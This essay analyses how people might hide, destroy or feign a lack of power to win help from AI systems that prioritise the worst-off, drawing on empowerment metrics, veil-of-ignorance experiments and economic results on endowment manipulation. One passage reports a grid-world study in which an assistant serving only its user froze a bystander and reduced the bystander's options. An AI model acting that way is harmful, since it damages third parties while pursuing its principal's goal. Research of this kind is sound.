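# Strategic self-disempowerment under AI systems that help the worst-off first

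## Worst-off-first AI and the measurement of power

Strategic self-disempowerment means lowering one's own power, or the appearance of it, to get more help. Any institution that helps the weak first gives people some reason to do this, and a few researchers have written the same priority into mathematical objectives for AI systems. A worst-off-first AI is one whose objective gives strict or very strong priority to the people with the least measured power. Power here means a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, regardless of which goals they actually have. Measured power is the AI system's numerical estimate of that ability, which can be wrong.

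Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, share one AI helper. Ana can bring about any one of eight outcomes she might want, and Ben can bring about either of two. The helper can make two more outcomes available to one of them. A worst-off-first helper chooses Ben, who then has four, while Ana still has eight. If Ana understands the rule, she can accept it or argue against it. She can also try to end up below Ben by hiding most of her outcomes from the helper, actually giving them up, or no longer working toward a ninth. How tempting this is depends on how the helper ranks the possible results and what it counts as power.

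### Maximin, leximin and the soft minimum

Maximin is the rule of choosing the outcome whose lowest individual level is highest. If the helper serves Ana, the lowest level is Ben's two. If it serves Ben, the lowest level is his four, so under maximin it should serve Ben. Levels above the lowest do not affect the choice. If Ben could not use the help at all, "Ana ten, Ben two" and "Ana eight, Ben two" would tie, and maximin would give no reason to help Ana even though doing so would leave Ben no worse off.

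Leximin avoids that problem by breaking maximin's ties according to the second-lowest level, then the third-lowest, and so on, so Ana would get the help that Ben cannot use. Both rules give the worst-off person absolute priority. As long as Ben remains below Ana, the smallest gain for him outweighs the largest gain for her.

A soft minimum is a smooth formula that gives the weakest people the most weight but still allows some trades between their power and other people's. It approaches maximin as its inequality-aversion parameter grows. A designer needs a unit of power before writing such a formula.

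### From empowerment to attainable goals

The unit comes from *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper on artificial agents by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. They generalized an idea known to players of the board game Othello, that having more available moves is on average an advantage. They treated an agent's actions as signals sent into the world and its later sensor readings as the signals received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that a sequence of *n* actions can carry into the sensor reading *n* steps later, over all ways of choosing the actions. An agent that can reliably produce *k* different readings has log₂ *k* bits, so eight readings give 3 bits and two give 1 bit. If nothing the agent does changes what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

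Channel capacity measures an agent's influence without reference to its goals, on the assumption that the agent picks the best possible mix of actions. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced it with a measure of human power based on the goals people could attain and a model of how well they would pursue them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, rebuilt the measure on explicit axioms and changed the notation. The later version has three levels.

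The lowest level is C, the discounted chance that a person attains one particular goal. A goal is a set of world states in which it counts as met. If the present state is among them, C equals 1. Otherwise, C is a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the average value of C over the possible next states. That average depends on how the AI system expects this person to act when pursuing the goal, how it expects other people to act, and what it will do itself. If the person is certain to reach the goal in two steps, C equals γ², which is 0.81 if γ is 0.9.

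The second level is individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the person's possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2, if a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

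The third level is aggregate power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

Here ξ is the inequality-aversion parameter, and P is the soft minimum. The AI system steers somewhat loosely, by design, toward futures in which P stays high over time.

The example of Ana and Ben shows how the formula behaves, using illustrative numbers that come from neither paper. If we ignore delays, Ana's eight certain outcomes give her 3 bits and Ben's two give him 1 bit. With ξ = 1, each person's term in the sum is one divided by their number of outcomes, so P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) ≈ 0.68. Helping Ben changes the sum to 1/8 + 1/4 and raises P to about 1.42, while helping Ana changes it to 1/10 + 1/2 and raises P only to about 0.74. No amount of help for Ana could raise P as much as giving Ben a third outcome, because her whole term is only 1/8 and Ben's third outcome removes 1/6 from the sum.

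Even the mildest setting that Heitzig and Potham consider, ξ = 1, strongly favours the worse-off person when people have very unequal power. It does so less between near-equals. If Ana had eight possible outcomes and Ben had seven, and the helper could open either two more for Ana or one more for Ben, the formula would favour Ana with ξ = 1, because 1/8 − 1/10 exceeds 1/7 − 1/8, but Ben with ξ = 5.

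Heitzig and Potham do not state the limit for large ξ, but it takes two lines to derive. Let m be the lowest individual power among n people. The sum contains the weakest person's term, 2^(−ξm), and no larger term, so it lies between 2^(−ξm) and n × 2^(−ξm). Taking −log₂ and dividing by ξ gives

m − (log₂ n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m,

and the gap closes as ξ grows. For Ana and Ben before any help, P/ξ is 0.678 at ξ = 1, 0.956 at ξ = 2 and 0.9997 at ξ = 5. The limit is Ben's 1 bit, and Ana's 3 bits have dropped out of the calculation.

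The exponential shape follows from the axioms in the 2026 paper. Some require P to depend only on individuals' levels of power and not on who holds which level, to rise with each level, and to rank changes without regard to the people they leave unaffected. Together these imply that P is a transformed sum. Another axiom requires that discounting everyone's capabilities alike never reverse a ranking, which leaves three families of curve. Only one family remains if P must also meet either of two conditions. The first is that moving power from a stronger to a weaker person always raises P. The second is that no gain, however large, can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful person.

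Two features of this construction matter for Ana. First, P contains each person's level of power and nothing about how the person arrived there. A Ben who had bad luck and a Ben who burned his own tools look the same to it. Second, measured power depends on how competent the AI system takes a person to be. Suppose the system models Ana as error-prone, with a rationality parameter β of 2 in the standard model that Heitzig and Potham use for imperfect choosers. She then has only about a 51 percent chance of getting the outcome she aims at among her eight. With ζ = 2 her measured power falls from 3 bits to about 1.08, barely above Ben's, although she has lost no option. (The same formula implies that a helper should offer such a person about six options, since a longer menu would lower her power.)

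### Why anyone would want this

Heitzig and Potham are mainly worried about AI systems that disempower people. An objective that simply added up everyone's power would let an AI strip one person of all choice if others gained enough, so their objective protects a person's last options. They prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0, which removes a last either-or choice, cannot be offset by raising k other people from 1 bit each to any level. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute a total of (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1, to the sum. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 1 and the others still contribute something, so the sum is higher and P is lower.

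Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for this reason in their 2025 paper and linked the choice to minimal individual rights. But at that setting the guarantee covers only k = 1. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5. It falls almost to 1 if one person loses their last choice and the other two become all-powerful, so the formula would accept that trade. To rule out such a trade against a million people at 1 bit, ξ has to be about 20, which makes the soft minimum equivalent to maximin for most practical purposes. A designer who wants this protection in a large population therefore gets an almost strictly worst-off-first AI, with whatever incentives that brings. The 2026 paper concedes that this much inequality aversion may look extreme.

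Ordinary people also choose to prioritise the worst-off under some conditions. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind report five online studies with 2,508 participants. The veil of ignorance is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls expected them to reason by maximin, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return.

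Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with an AI assistant that could add to someone's harvest. The other three members were computer bots, though participants in all but one study believed they were human. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense and were assigned at random. Participants chose the assistant's rule: collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields. They made this choice either behind the veil, before learning their field, or in a control condition, where they already knew it.

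The odds ratios below compare the two conditions. A value of 2 means the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Task described on screen | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
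| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

The two large studies give the more believable estimate of the effect, slightly more than a doubling of the odds. Choices made behind the veil also lasted. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off then learned that they would hold a good field in a further round, so the rule would disadvantage them. Of these, 66 percent of the veil group kept their choice, against 30 percent of the control group. Caution does not seem to be the main reason for choices made behind the veil. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in these choices, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2 percent.

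Study 5 weakens the case for reading these results as a mandate. It removed the verbal descriptions but still showed participants bar charts of who would get what, and the effect disappeared. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning of this kind needs words. A null result from 235 people cannot show that the effect is absent, but study 1 found a large effect with about the same number. Participants also had only two rules to choose from, and neither combined a guaranteed floor with maximisation, a mixture that did well in earlier experiments on distributive justice. The studies therefore support putting the worst-off first over maximising the total, but they do not show how strict people would want that priority to be.

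### Hiding, destroying and not building power

Ana could respond in three ways. She could hide power by keeping a resource or skill while making the AI system believe she lacks it. She could destroy power by giving up options she had. Or she could not build power, saving herself the effort of gaining options because help will make up much of the difference. All three count as self-disempowerment because each leaves her measured power lower than it would otherwise be.

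Economists long ago distinguished between traders hiding their resources and destroying them. Thomson (2010), in *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies*, reviews the known ways to manipulate a rule that allocates goods by controlling what one brings to it. Under ordinary market-clearing prices, a trader can sometimes gain by withholding part of an endowment, destroying part of it, or giving part of it to someone else. Thomson notes that withholding is a particular concern because a person can do it alone, whereas borrowing to look richer requires a willing lender. A person can also hide skills from an AI helper without anyone else's cooperation.

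The three forms call for different remedies. If Ana hides seven of her eight outcomes, her measured power is too low, and a better measurement would expose her. Better measurement will not deter her from destroying them, because her power really is low afterwards. Destroying them also leaves her worse off, since if the helper then gives her its two outcomes, she ends with three instead of the ten she would have had by hiding them. Not building power is even harder to detect, because there is no act to observe. A person who never learned to drive may have been avoiding the effort, or may have lacked the money, time or interest, and an AI system that observes only the missing skill cannot tell which.

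### Studies that hold human behaviour fixed

None of the research above allows these responses to occur. Weidinger and colleagues assigned fields at random, and help depended on the field. In the real-time game of study 3, a participant with a dense field could harvest badly, on purpose or not, and finish last. The assistant still did not help that participant, because its rule was based on who was disadvantaged at the start of the round. The researchers excluded 421 participants from one analysis because their harvests did not follow the expected order. Since slacking could never attract help, the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have tried it.

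Heitzig and Potham build the restriction into the mathematics. Their AI system plans with a given model of how each person behaves in each situation and with each goal, and that model does not change when the AI's policy changes. They say explicitly that people do not play a best response to the policy, because people cannot observe it. People in the model can adapt to what the AI has done in the past, so self-disempowerment is still possible if someone who has seen help go to the weak several times learns from it. But the model would have to include this behaviour already, and the situations they analyse do not include it. The 2025 paper's only simulation had one person, who had nobody to compete with for help.

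The closest experiment on AI help and unequal power is in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues at the University of Washington. They placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to serve only the user. In 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on which of four ability levels and two training objectives the assistant had, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. The 96 percent figure came from an assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal and used its ability to freeze the bystander in place. The team also tried an assistant that maximised the plain sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, but significantly reduced the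 user's reward. The experiment did not test a worst-off-first AI, because a plain sum gives no priority to the weaker party.

In these grid worlds, too, the simulated people could not respond strategically. The user and the bystander followed fixed route-planning programs toward their goals, so a bystander could not learn, for instance, that standing in a corner brings help. Yang and colleagues left the study of bystanders who adapt to the assistant to future work.

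A brief search found no study in which people could lower their own power when dealing with an AI system that helps the least powerful first, and so no direct measurement of how often people would do this or by what means. The available evidence consists of calculations of when doing so would benefit them, and analogies from what people have done under human institutions that favour the weak, such as welfare programmes, medical queues, foreign aid and sports leagues.

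## When having less power brings a gain

This time Ana and Ben start level, with 10 units of resources each, and a person with more units has more power. Their AI helper has 10 units to give away. It can divide them as finely as it likes, and it follows leximin, so it gives 5 to each and both end at 15. (All figures for Ana and Ben are illustrative.)

Suppose Ana destroys 6 of her units before the helper acts. She now starts at 4 and Ben at 10. The helper spends 6 units bringing her up to Ben's level and splits the other 4 between them, so both end at 12. Ana receives 3 more units of help than she otherwise would, but she ends up 3 units worse off, and so does Ben, who destroyed nothing.

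If Ana hides the 6 units instead, the helper sees the same 4 and 10 and gives the same help. She then takes them back.

| What Ana does | Help to Ana | Help to Ben | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Destroys 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Hides 6 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |

Destroying *d* units, up to 10, leaves both people at 15 − d/2. Hiding *h* units leaves Ben at 15 − h/2 and Ana at 15 + h/2. If she hides everything she has, she receives all the help and ends with 20.

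In practice, much of what people hide goes to waste. A skill gets rusty, and money in a relative's account may not all come back. If Ana recovers a share *r* of what she hid, she ends with 15 − h/2 + rh, so she gains if *r* is above one half. The threshold falls as the group grows. Among *n* people who start at the same level, with enough help to close the gap, each unit that disappears from view lowers everyone's final measured level by 1/n. Ana therefore gains if she recovers more than 1/n of what she hid. In a group of a thousand, she could lose 99.8 percent of it and still gain. If she destroyed it outright, she would lose only a thousandth of a unit for each unit destroyed, because the other 999 people would bear the rest.

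These results also hold without strict maximin. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises their soft minimum to split a divisible resource equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with resources. If each unit lets a person bring about one more outcome, the soft minimum with ξ = 1 also puts Ana and Ben at 15 units each, and at 12 each after Ana destroys 6.

### Why destroying does not pay when help is divisible

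The loss in the example has a short proof. Let *v* be the highest minimum the helper can achieve before Ana destroys anything, and *v′* the highest it can achieve afterwards.

1. Assume that destruction only shrinks what the helper can achieve. That is, for every result still possible afterwards, there was a result possible before in which nobody had less. Then *v′* cannot exceed *v*.
2. Before the destruction Ana would have ended at *v* or higher, since nobody ends below the minimum.
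3. If she ends at the minimum after the destruction, she has *v′*, which is at most *v*. She has not gained.

So Ana can gain from destruction only if she ends above the minimum. Divisible help closes off that possibility for anyone who receives some of it. If Ana had received help and still stood above the lowest people, the helper could have moved a sliver of it from her to them and raised the minimum, so it would not have been following maximin. An Ana who receives no help is simply missing what she destroyed. (This assumes that everyone can use the help.)

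The soft minimum needs a slightly different argument because it depends on more than the lowest level. When help is divisible, the helper gives each unit to the person for whom it raises P most. If Ana destroys something, the helper would have to take help away from other people to bring her back to her old level. As their levels fell, another unit for them would raise P by more than before, so the helper stops before Ana has regained everything. This holds as long as a unit of help always adds the same number of outcomes.

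Economists call the underlying property monotonicity. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied it for bargaining problems. Each problem has a set of feasible combinations of utility and a disagreement point, which is what each person gets if the talks fail. The egalitarian solution starts at the disagreement point and raises everyone by the same amount until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. If the feasible set grows while the disagreement point stays fixed, everyone can rise at least as far as before, so nobody loses. It follows that nobody gains when the set shrinks and the disagreement point stays fixed. Kalai showed that, given some other mild conditions, only the proportional solutions are monotonic. These raise people in fixed ratios, and the egalitarian solution is the case where the ratios are equal. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions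 to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to games in which any subgroup can also cooperate on its own.

The egalitarian solution is a close but imperfect match for a worst-off-first AI. The AI sets the disagreement point at zero for everyone, whatever they own, because it levels people's final positions, not their gains. More importantly, the egalitarian solution wastes possible gains by stopping once it can no longer raise everyone together, while a leximin helper lets one person go higher if others can't. Ana's chances of profiting from destruction come from this room above the minimum.

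### Withholding and destroying in exchange economies

Fujinaka and Wakayama (2025), in *Endowment manipulations involving population variations in object exchange problems*, date the study of destruction to 1974 and the study of withholding and hiding to Andrew Postlewaite's 1979 paper *Manipulation via Endowments*. Postlewaite considered rules for reallocating people's goods that are efficient (no change could help one person without hurting another) and individually rational (nobody ends up worse off than with their own goods). He showed that under every such rule, someone can gain in some situations by withholding goods and consuming them later. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proved that this holds for every efficient rule, even one that is not individually rational, whether people recover all or only part of what they withheld. The result therefore also applies to efficient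 rules that put the poorest trader first.

Destruction is easier to prevent than withholding. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, calls a rule own-endowment monotonic if starting with more never leaves a person worse off, or equivalently, if nobody can gain by destroying their own goods. Thomson notes that efficient, individually rational rules with this property are easy to construct, but none exist that also ensure nobody would prefer someone else's trade to their own. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, describes Postlewaite's result as covering both destruction and withholding. That is hard to reconcile with Thomson's remark, and the result appears to cover only withholding.

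Ordinary markets fail on both counts. Lahiri gives a simple example, shown here with one permitted choice of parameters. A seller owns 6 units of a good, and a buyer owns none but has money. Each values the first two units they consume at 5 apiece and any further units at 1. With 6 units on the market, the price is 1, and the seller ends with consumption and money worth 14. If the seller destroys 3 units, the price rises to 5 and the seller ends with 15. If the seller instead withholds those 3 units and consumes them after trading, the total is between 18 and 22, depending on how many units the buyer takes.

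Destroying pays here because scarcity raises the price of whatever the seller has left. Under a levelling AI, there is no price to push up, and burning some of what Ana has makes the rest no more valuable to her. So the market result does not apply to her, but withholding is better than destroying in both settings.

Kidney exchange is a real-world analogy. Some patients have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them, and a shared pool lets such pairs swap donors. Fujinaka and Wakayama cite earlier work by Ashlagi and Roth, who observed hospitals matching their easy pairs internally and entering only the hard-to-match ones in the pool. This makes each hospital look worse supplied than it is. The hospitals are withholding resources from the pool rather than destroying them, because the easy pairs still get their transplants.

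### Indivisible help

Much help can't be divided, such as an operation or a place on a course. Suppose Ana has 10 units, Ben has 9, and the helper must give an 8-unit gift whole to one of them. The gift goes to Ben, who has less, and Ana stays at 10. If Ana first destroys 2 of her units, she has 8, one fewer than Ben, so she gets the gift and ends with 16.

The same switch happens with the soft minimum. Units are again numbers of outcomes, with ξ = 1, and a smaller sum means a higher P.

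| Ana starts with | Gift goes to | Ana and Ben end with | Lowest level | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ana | 18 and 9 | 9 | 0.167 | 2.58 |
| 10 | Ben | 10 and 17 | 10 | 0.159 | 2.65 |
| 8 | Ana | 16 and 9 | 9 | 0.174 | 2.53 |
| 8 | Ben | 8 and 17 | 8 | 0.184 | 2.44 |

Changing ξ to any other positive value would not alter either choice, because the same number of extra outcomes raises P more when it goes to the person with fewer.

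Ana gains 6 units and Ben loses 8, so their total falls from 27 to 25. The proof above still holds, since the minimum has fallen from 10 to 9, but Ana can gain because Ben is now the worst off. A helper that applied the egalitarian solution literally would not have given her this incentive. It would have held both people at 10 before the destruction and at 9 after it, discarding any part of the gift that exceeded the common level. Few people would want such a helper, but the comparison shows that Ana's incentive comes from distributing that excess instead of discarding it.

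Destroying units brings a gain whenever the gap between the two people is smaller than the gift, because Ana has to destroy just over the gap and then receives the whole gift. She would gain more by hiding 2 units instead, which would leave her with 18.

Scarcity matters as much as indivisibility. If the helper has a second gift of 8 to give and Ana destroys nothing, she and Ben get one gift each, so Ben ends with 17 and Ana with 18. If Ana destroys 2 units, she still gets exactly one gift and ends with 16. She has lost 2 units only to get her gift sooner. That could be worth it if help is urgent or the gifts might run out, but when modest gifts keep coming, the situation is close to that of divisible help.

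Conversely, a divisible resource can behave like an indivisible gift. For example, half the price of an operation may buy no additional power. When power rises steeply enough with resources, Heitzig and Potham's AI will prefer to concentrate them on one person, and Ana can again gain by dropping below Ben in power.

Their AI also doesn't always choose the action it rates best, which weakens the incentive. It picks each action with a probability proportional to 2 raised to β_r times the action's expected long-term power, where β_r sets how strictly it maximises. Suppose the gift is its only decision and long-term power is P. At β_r = 50, destroying 2 units raises Ana's chance of getting the gift from 8 to 95 percent and her expected final level from 10.7 to 15.6. At β_r = 10, it raises her chance from 38 to 64 percent, but her expected level only from 13.05 to 13.11. At β_r = 5, destroying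 anything would lower her expected level, but the AI would give the gift to the better-off person 44 percent of the time even when everyone is honest.

Misreported preferences cause a similar problem when goods are indivisible. In *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2018) proved that minimising the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rewards some people for lying about what they value. They proved the same for two related indices of their own.

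### Options that the AI would use against their owner

A better-off person can also gain from destruction without receiving any help. Suppose a shared water supply runs past Ana's field, and a valve on her land lets the helper divert some of it to Ben. With the valve closed, Ben has 1 unit of power and Ana has 5. Opening it gives Ben 2 and leaves Ana with 3. Under maximin, the helper opens the valve because this raises the minimum from 1 to 2. The helper also opens it under the soft minimum with ξ = 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 is less than 1/1 + 1/5.

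If Ana smashes the valve, the only result the helper can still bring about is the one in which Ben has 1 and she has 5. She gains 2 units by removing a possibility. The minimum has again fallen and she ends above it, as the proof requires. This time, though, she wants to put her advantage beyond the helper's reach, much as someone might move money into a form the state can't tax. She isn't trying to look needy, and she would gain nothing by dropping below Ben.

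This case arises only if the helper can take from one person to benefit another, or at least redirect something a person was enjoying. If the helper can only add to what people have, Ana has no reason to smash the valve. Designers may therefore reduce this incentive by limiting what the AI is allowed to redistribute, but this leaves Ben at 1.

### Benefits that the AI does not measure

The proof compares final levels of power, so it says nothing about a benefit that those levels leave out. In the first example, destroying 6 units cost Ana 3. Suppose those units were a professional licence and a second language, both of which take time to keep up. If the saved time is worth more than 3 units to her and the helper does not count it, letting them lapse leaves her better off by her own lights, even though her power has fallen. (The same reasoning applies to effort that she never makes in the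 first place.)

When *n* people start level, someone who lets a unit lapse loses only 1/*n* of a unit after the helper has levelled everyone. In a group of two, the saved effort must therefore be worth at least half a unit to make up for the loss. A thousandth of a unit is enough in a group of a thousand, and almost any saved effort would be worth that much. The proof that destruction never brings a gain is correct, but it offers little protection in a large population because the loss is so small that an unmeasured convenience can outweigh it.

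### The race to the bottom

So far Ben has stood still while Ana manoeuvred. If he understands the rule too, he can answer in kind.

Both people start with 10 units again, and the helper has a single indivisible gift worth 8. The two people decide at the same time how much to destroy. The helper then gives the gift to whoever has less left, tossing a coin if they are equal. This is an all-pay auction, in which everyone gives up their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Here, the bids are the units destroyed.

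No fixed pair of bids is stable. If Ben were sure to destroy 3 units, Ana would destroy slightly more, then he would want to outdo her, and so on up to 8, where it becomes better to drop out and destroy nothing. In the stable outcome, each of them picks an amount at random, with every amount from 0 to 8 equally likely. If Ben does this and Ana destroys *d* units, she wins with probability d/8, so her expected prize is 8 × d/8 = d, the same as the amount she destroyed. She therefore breaks even on average with any amount from 0 to 8, and loses by destroying more than 8. This gives her no reason to stop choosing at random, and the same is true for Ben.

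Each person destroys 4 units on average, so the total expected destruction is 8, the whole value of the help. Each person ends with 10 on average, the same as without an AI helper. Although the AI was built to raise the lowest level, it lowers it from 10 to about 7.3 on average, because the loser of the auction destroys an average of 2.7 units and gets no help.

The result depends on several assumptions. Ana and Ben care only about how many units they can expect to end up with, and the gift is worth the same to both. Each knows the other's starting level but must choose how much to destroy without seeing the other's choice. The helper gives once, only to whoever has the least, and ignores how they came to have so little. Destroyed units can't be recovered. If Ana and Ben could instead hide units without losing any, both would hide everything, a coin toss would decide who got the gift, and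 nothing would be wasted, but the helper's measurements would be useless.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose Ana has to choose first and Ben can see what she does. If she destroys any amount below 8, he can win by destroying slightly more, so she destroys nothing. He then destroys a tiny amount and takes the gift. Almost all the waste disappears, and whoever moves last has the advantage.

A small difference in starting levels does not stop the race. If Ana has 10 and Ben 9, she must destroy 1 unit to draw level. In the stable outcome, Ben gains 1 unit on average and Ana gains nothing, so together they destroy 7 of the gift's 8 units. Ana's profit of 6 in the earlier example depended on Ben not responding. The race stops only if the gap is at least 8, the full value of the gift.

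People with very little can fare worst. If two people each start with 3 units and the gift is worth 8, the stable outcome is that both destroy everything they have, and one ends with 8 while the other ends with nothing. Each gives up 3 units for a 50% chance of getting 8, which is an expected gain of 1. Anyone who kept even a small amount would be certain to miss out on the gift.

Adding more people changes how the waste is distributed but not its expected total, which remains 8. Among *n* people with equal starts of at least 8, the stable probability that a person destroys no more than *d* is (d/8) raised to the power 1/(n − 1), and the average per person is 8/n. With 100 people, about 95 percent destroy less than 0.08 units and a few destroy a great deal, so an observer who looked at typical behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. Adding gifts does not help until there are enough for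 everyone. If each person can use only one gift and there is at least one too few, the person who destroys least gets none. Competition then drives everyone's expected profit to zero, and the expected total destruction equals the gifts' combined value.

Uncertainty about other people's levels can stop the race. Suppose Ana and Ben each know their own level, but know only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20. If Ben destroys nothing, each unit Ana destroys raises her chance of being the lowest by at most a tenth. Since the gift is worth 8 units, she gains at most 0.8 units on average for each unit she loses. She is better off destroying nothing, and Ben can reason in the same way. If the range were narrower than 8 units, destroying resources would leave her better off.

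That protection weakens as more people join. With ten people spread over the same range, someone at 11 has a 39 percent chance of being the lowest. If nobody else destroys anything, destroying one unit makes this certain and raises the person's expected gift by 4.9 units. Someone at 19 would have to destroy about 9 units to be equally sure, which is more than the gift is worth. So the temptation is concentrated among people already near the bottom, whom the AI is supposed to help. For none of the ten to be tempted, their levels would have to be spread over at least 72 units.

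How many people decide independently also matters. *Rationing through Classification*, a theoretical paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, examines organ allocation when transplant centres choose their patients' treatments and those treatments affect who gets an organ. With many centres, the distortion in treatment resembles what would happen if every patient chose alone, and it shrinks as competition between centres falls. In the extreme case, one guardian who cared equally about Ana and Ben would decide for both. One of them would get the gift whatever happened, so the guardian would have no reason to destroy anything to win it.

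## Hiding resources and feigning incompetence

Ana did better by hiding 6 units than by destroying them because she could recover them later. But to hide anything, she has to get a false number into the helper's measurement. She can do this in two places if the AI system measures power as Heitzig and Potham propose.

The helper relies on an inventory of what Ana can do, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to her in each, and the chance that an action leads to a given next state. Ana falsifies it when she hides a savings account, a driving licence or a well-connected cousin, because the helper then plans as if the actions that depend on them did not exist. The helper also relies on a model of how well she acts. In the version that Heitzig and Potham sketch, people sometimes follow habit and otherwise make deliberate but error-prone choices, and the rationality parameter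 β sets how error-prone these are. Ana falsifies this model by fumbling on purpose. She doesn't need to hide her savings if the helper concludes that she can't manage them.

Feigning incompetence leaves nothing for an inspector to find, unlike hiding a car in a garage, which a search would reveal. But the pretense takes more effort to maintain, because every competent act the AI system sees is evidence against it.

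### How far feigned incompetence lowers measured power

Heitzig and Potham's simplest choice problem is enough to put numbers on this. A person chooses among *k* actions. Each leads for certain to a different final outcome, and each outcome is one possible goal. Whatever the goal, the standard Boltzmann model of imperfect choice puts the chance of picking the right action at

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

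and individual power becomes

I = log₂(k × C^ζ).

Suppose Ana has four options, ζ is 2 and her true β is 3. She picks the right action with probability 20.1/23.1, or 0.87, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.87²), about 1.60 bits. If she convinces the helper that her β is only 1, the helper's estimate of that probability drops to 2.72/5.72, or 0.48, and her measured power falls to about −0.15 bits, even though she still has all four options. Hiding two options instead would have lowered her measured power only to 0.86 bits.

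The value is negative because only final outcomes count as goals in this problem. In the general formula, the present state always meets some goal, so power is never negative.

### Help that fits the wrong weakness

The pretence can backfire, because the helper will fit its help to the person it thinks it sees. Since too long a menu lowers an error-prone person's power, Heitzig and Potham use the same problem to work out the best length. Setting the derivative of I with respect to *k* to zero gives about

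k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, that is 19 options for someone with a β of 3 and about 2 for someone with a β of 1. The table shows what different menus are worth to each person.

| Options offered | Right choice if β is 1 | Power if β is 1 | Right choice if β is 3 | Power if β is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.10 bits | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 4 | 48% | −0.15 bits | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 10 | 23% | −0.89 bits | 69% | 2.25 bits |
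| 19 | 13% | −1.61 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |

If Ana were honest, she would get 19 options and 2.40 bits of power. A helper that assumes her β is 1 aims for her to have only two options, so it will take away two of her four if it can. Her measured power then rises from −0.15 to 0.10 bits, while her real power falls from 1.60 to 0.86 bits.

Coaching would also be mostly wasted on her. With four options, nobody's power can exceed 2 bits, so lessons that made her choose perfectly would add 0.40 bits to her real power, although the helper would expect them to add 2.15. Hiding resources has the same problem, since someone who hides a car and receives a bus pass gains little.

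This check is only partial, because some help is worth as much to a competent person as to a clumsy one. Suppose Ana and Ben each have to wait one time step before they can act, and the helper can spare one of them the wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting reduces either person's power by 0.30 bits, however well they choose. Both have a β of 3, but Ben has only three options, so without the wait he would have 1.31 bits and Ana would have 1.60. A worst-off-first helper therefore spares Ben. If Ana lowers her inferred β to 2.4, her measured power drops just below his, and the helper spares her instead.

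Ana can feign incompetence with few deliberate mistakes. With four options, a person with a β of 3 chooses correctly 87 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 2.4 about 79 percent. Eight deliberate mistakes in a hundred attempts would lower Ana's measured power as much as hiding one of her four options. The helper would then offer her 10 options instead of 19, which would reduce her real power by only 0.15 bits, half of what she would gain by skipping the wait.

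She may not even lose anything by making these mistakes. To recognise a mistake, the helper has to know what she was trying to do, and Heitzig and Potham's AI is designed not to form beliefs about people's actual goals. If it relies on what she says, she can say she is going to the station, then walk to the library, where she wanted to go all along, and the helper will record an error. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations and cite a study that classified people's mental workload from brain-wave recordings. Brain waves are presumably harder to fake than a wrong turn, but few people would want a helper that needs to record them.

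### What people hide from a needs test

The available analogies, from laboratory games and welfare programmes, apply only to hiding resources. Their tests measure what people have, which gives nobody a reason to feign incompetence.

Claessens and colleagues (2021), in *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden*, built an economic game with two rules: ask for help only when in need, and give help if able. They ran it with 82 people online, 80 students and another 42 people online, all in the United States, and compared games with visible resources to games with hidden ones. When resources were hidden, participants more often asked for help they did not need and more often refused requests they could have met. Ana has the same two motives to hide resources from an AI helper, since hiding can attract help and stop the helper from redirecting what she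 has. Because the samples are small, the experiments are better evidence that visibility matters than of how much it matters.

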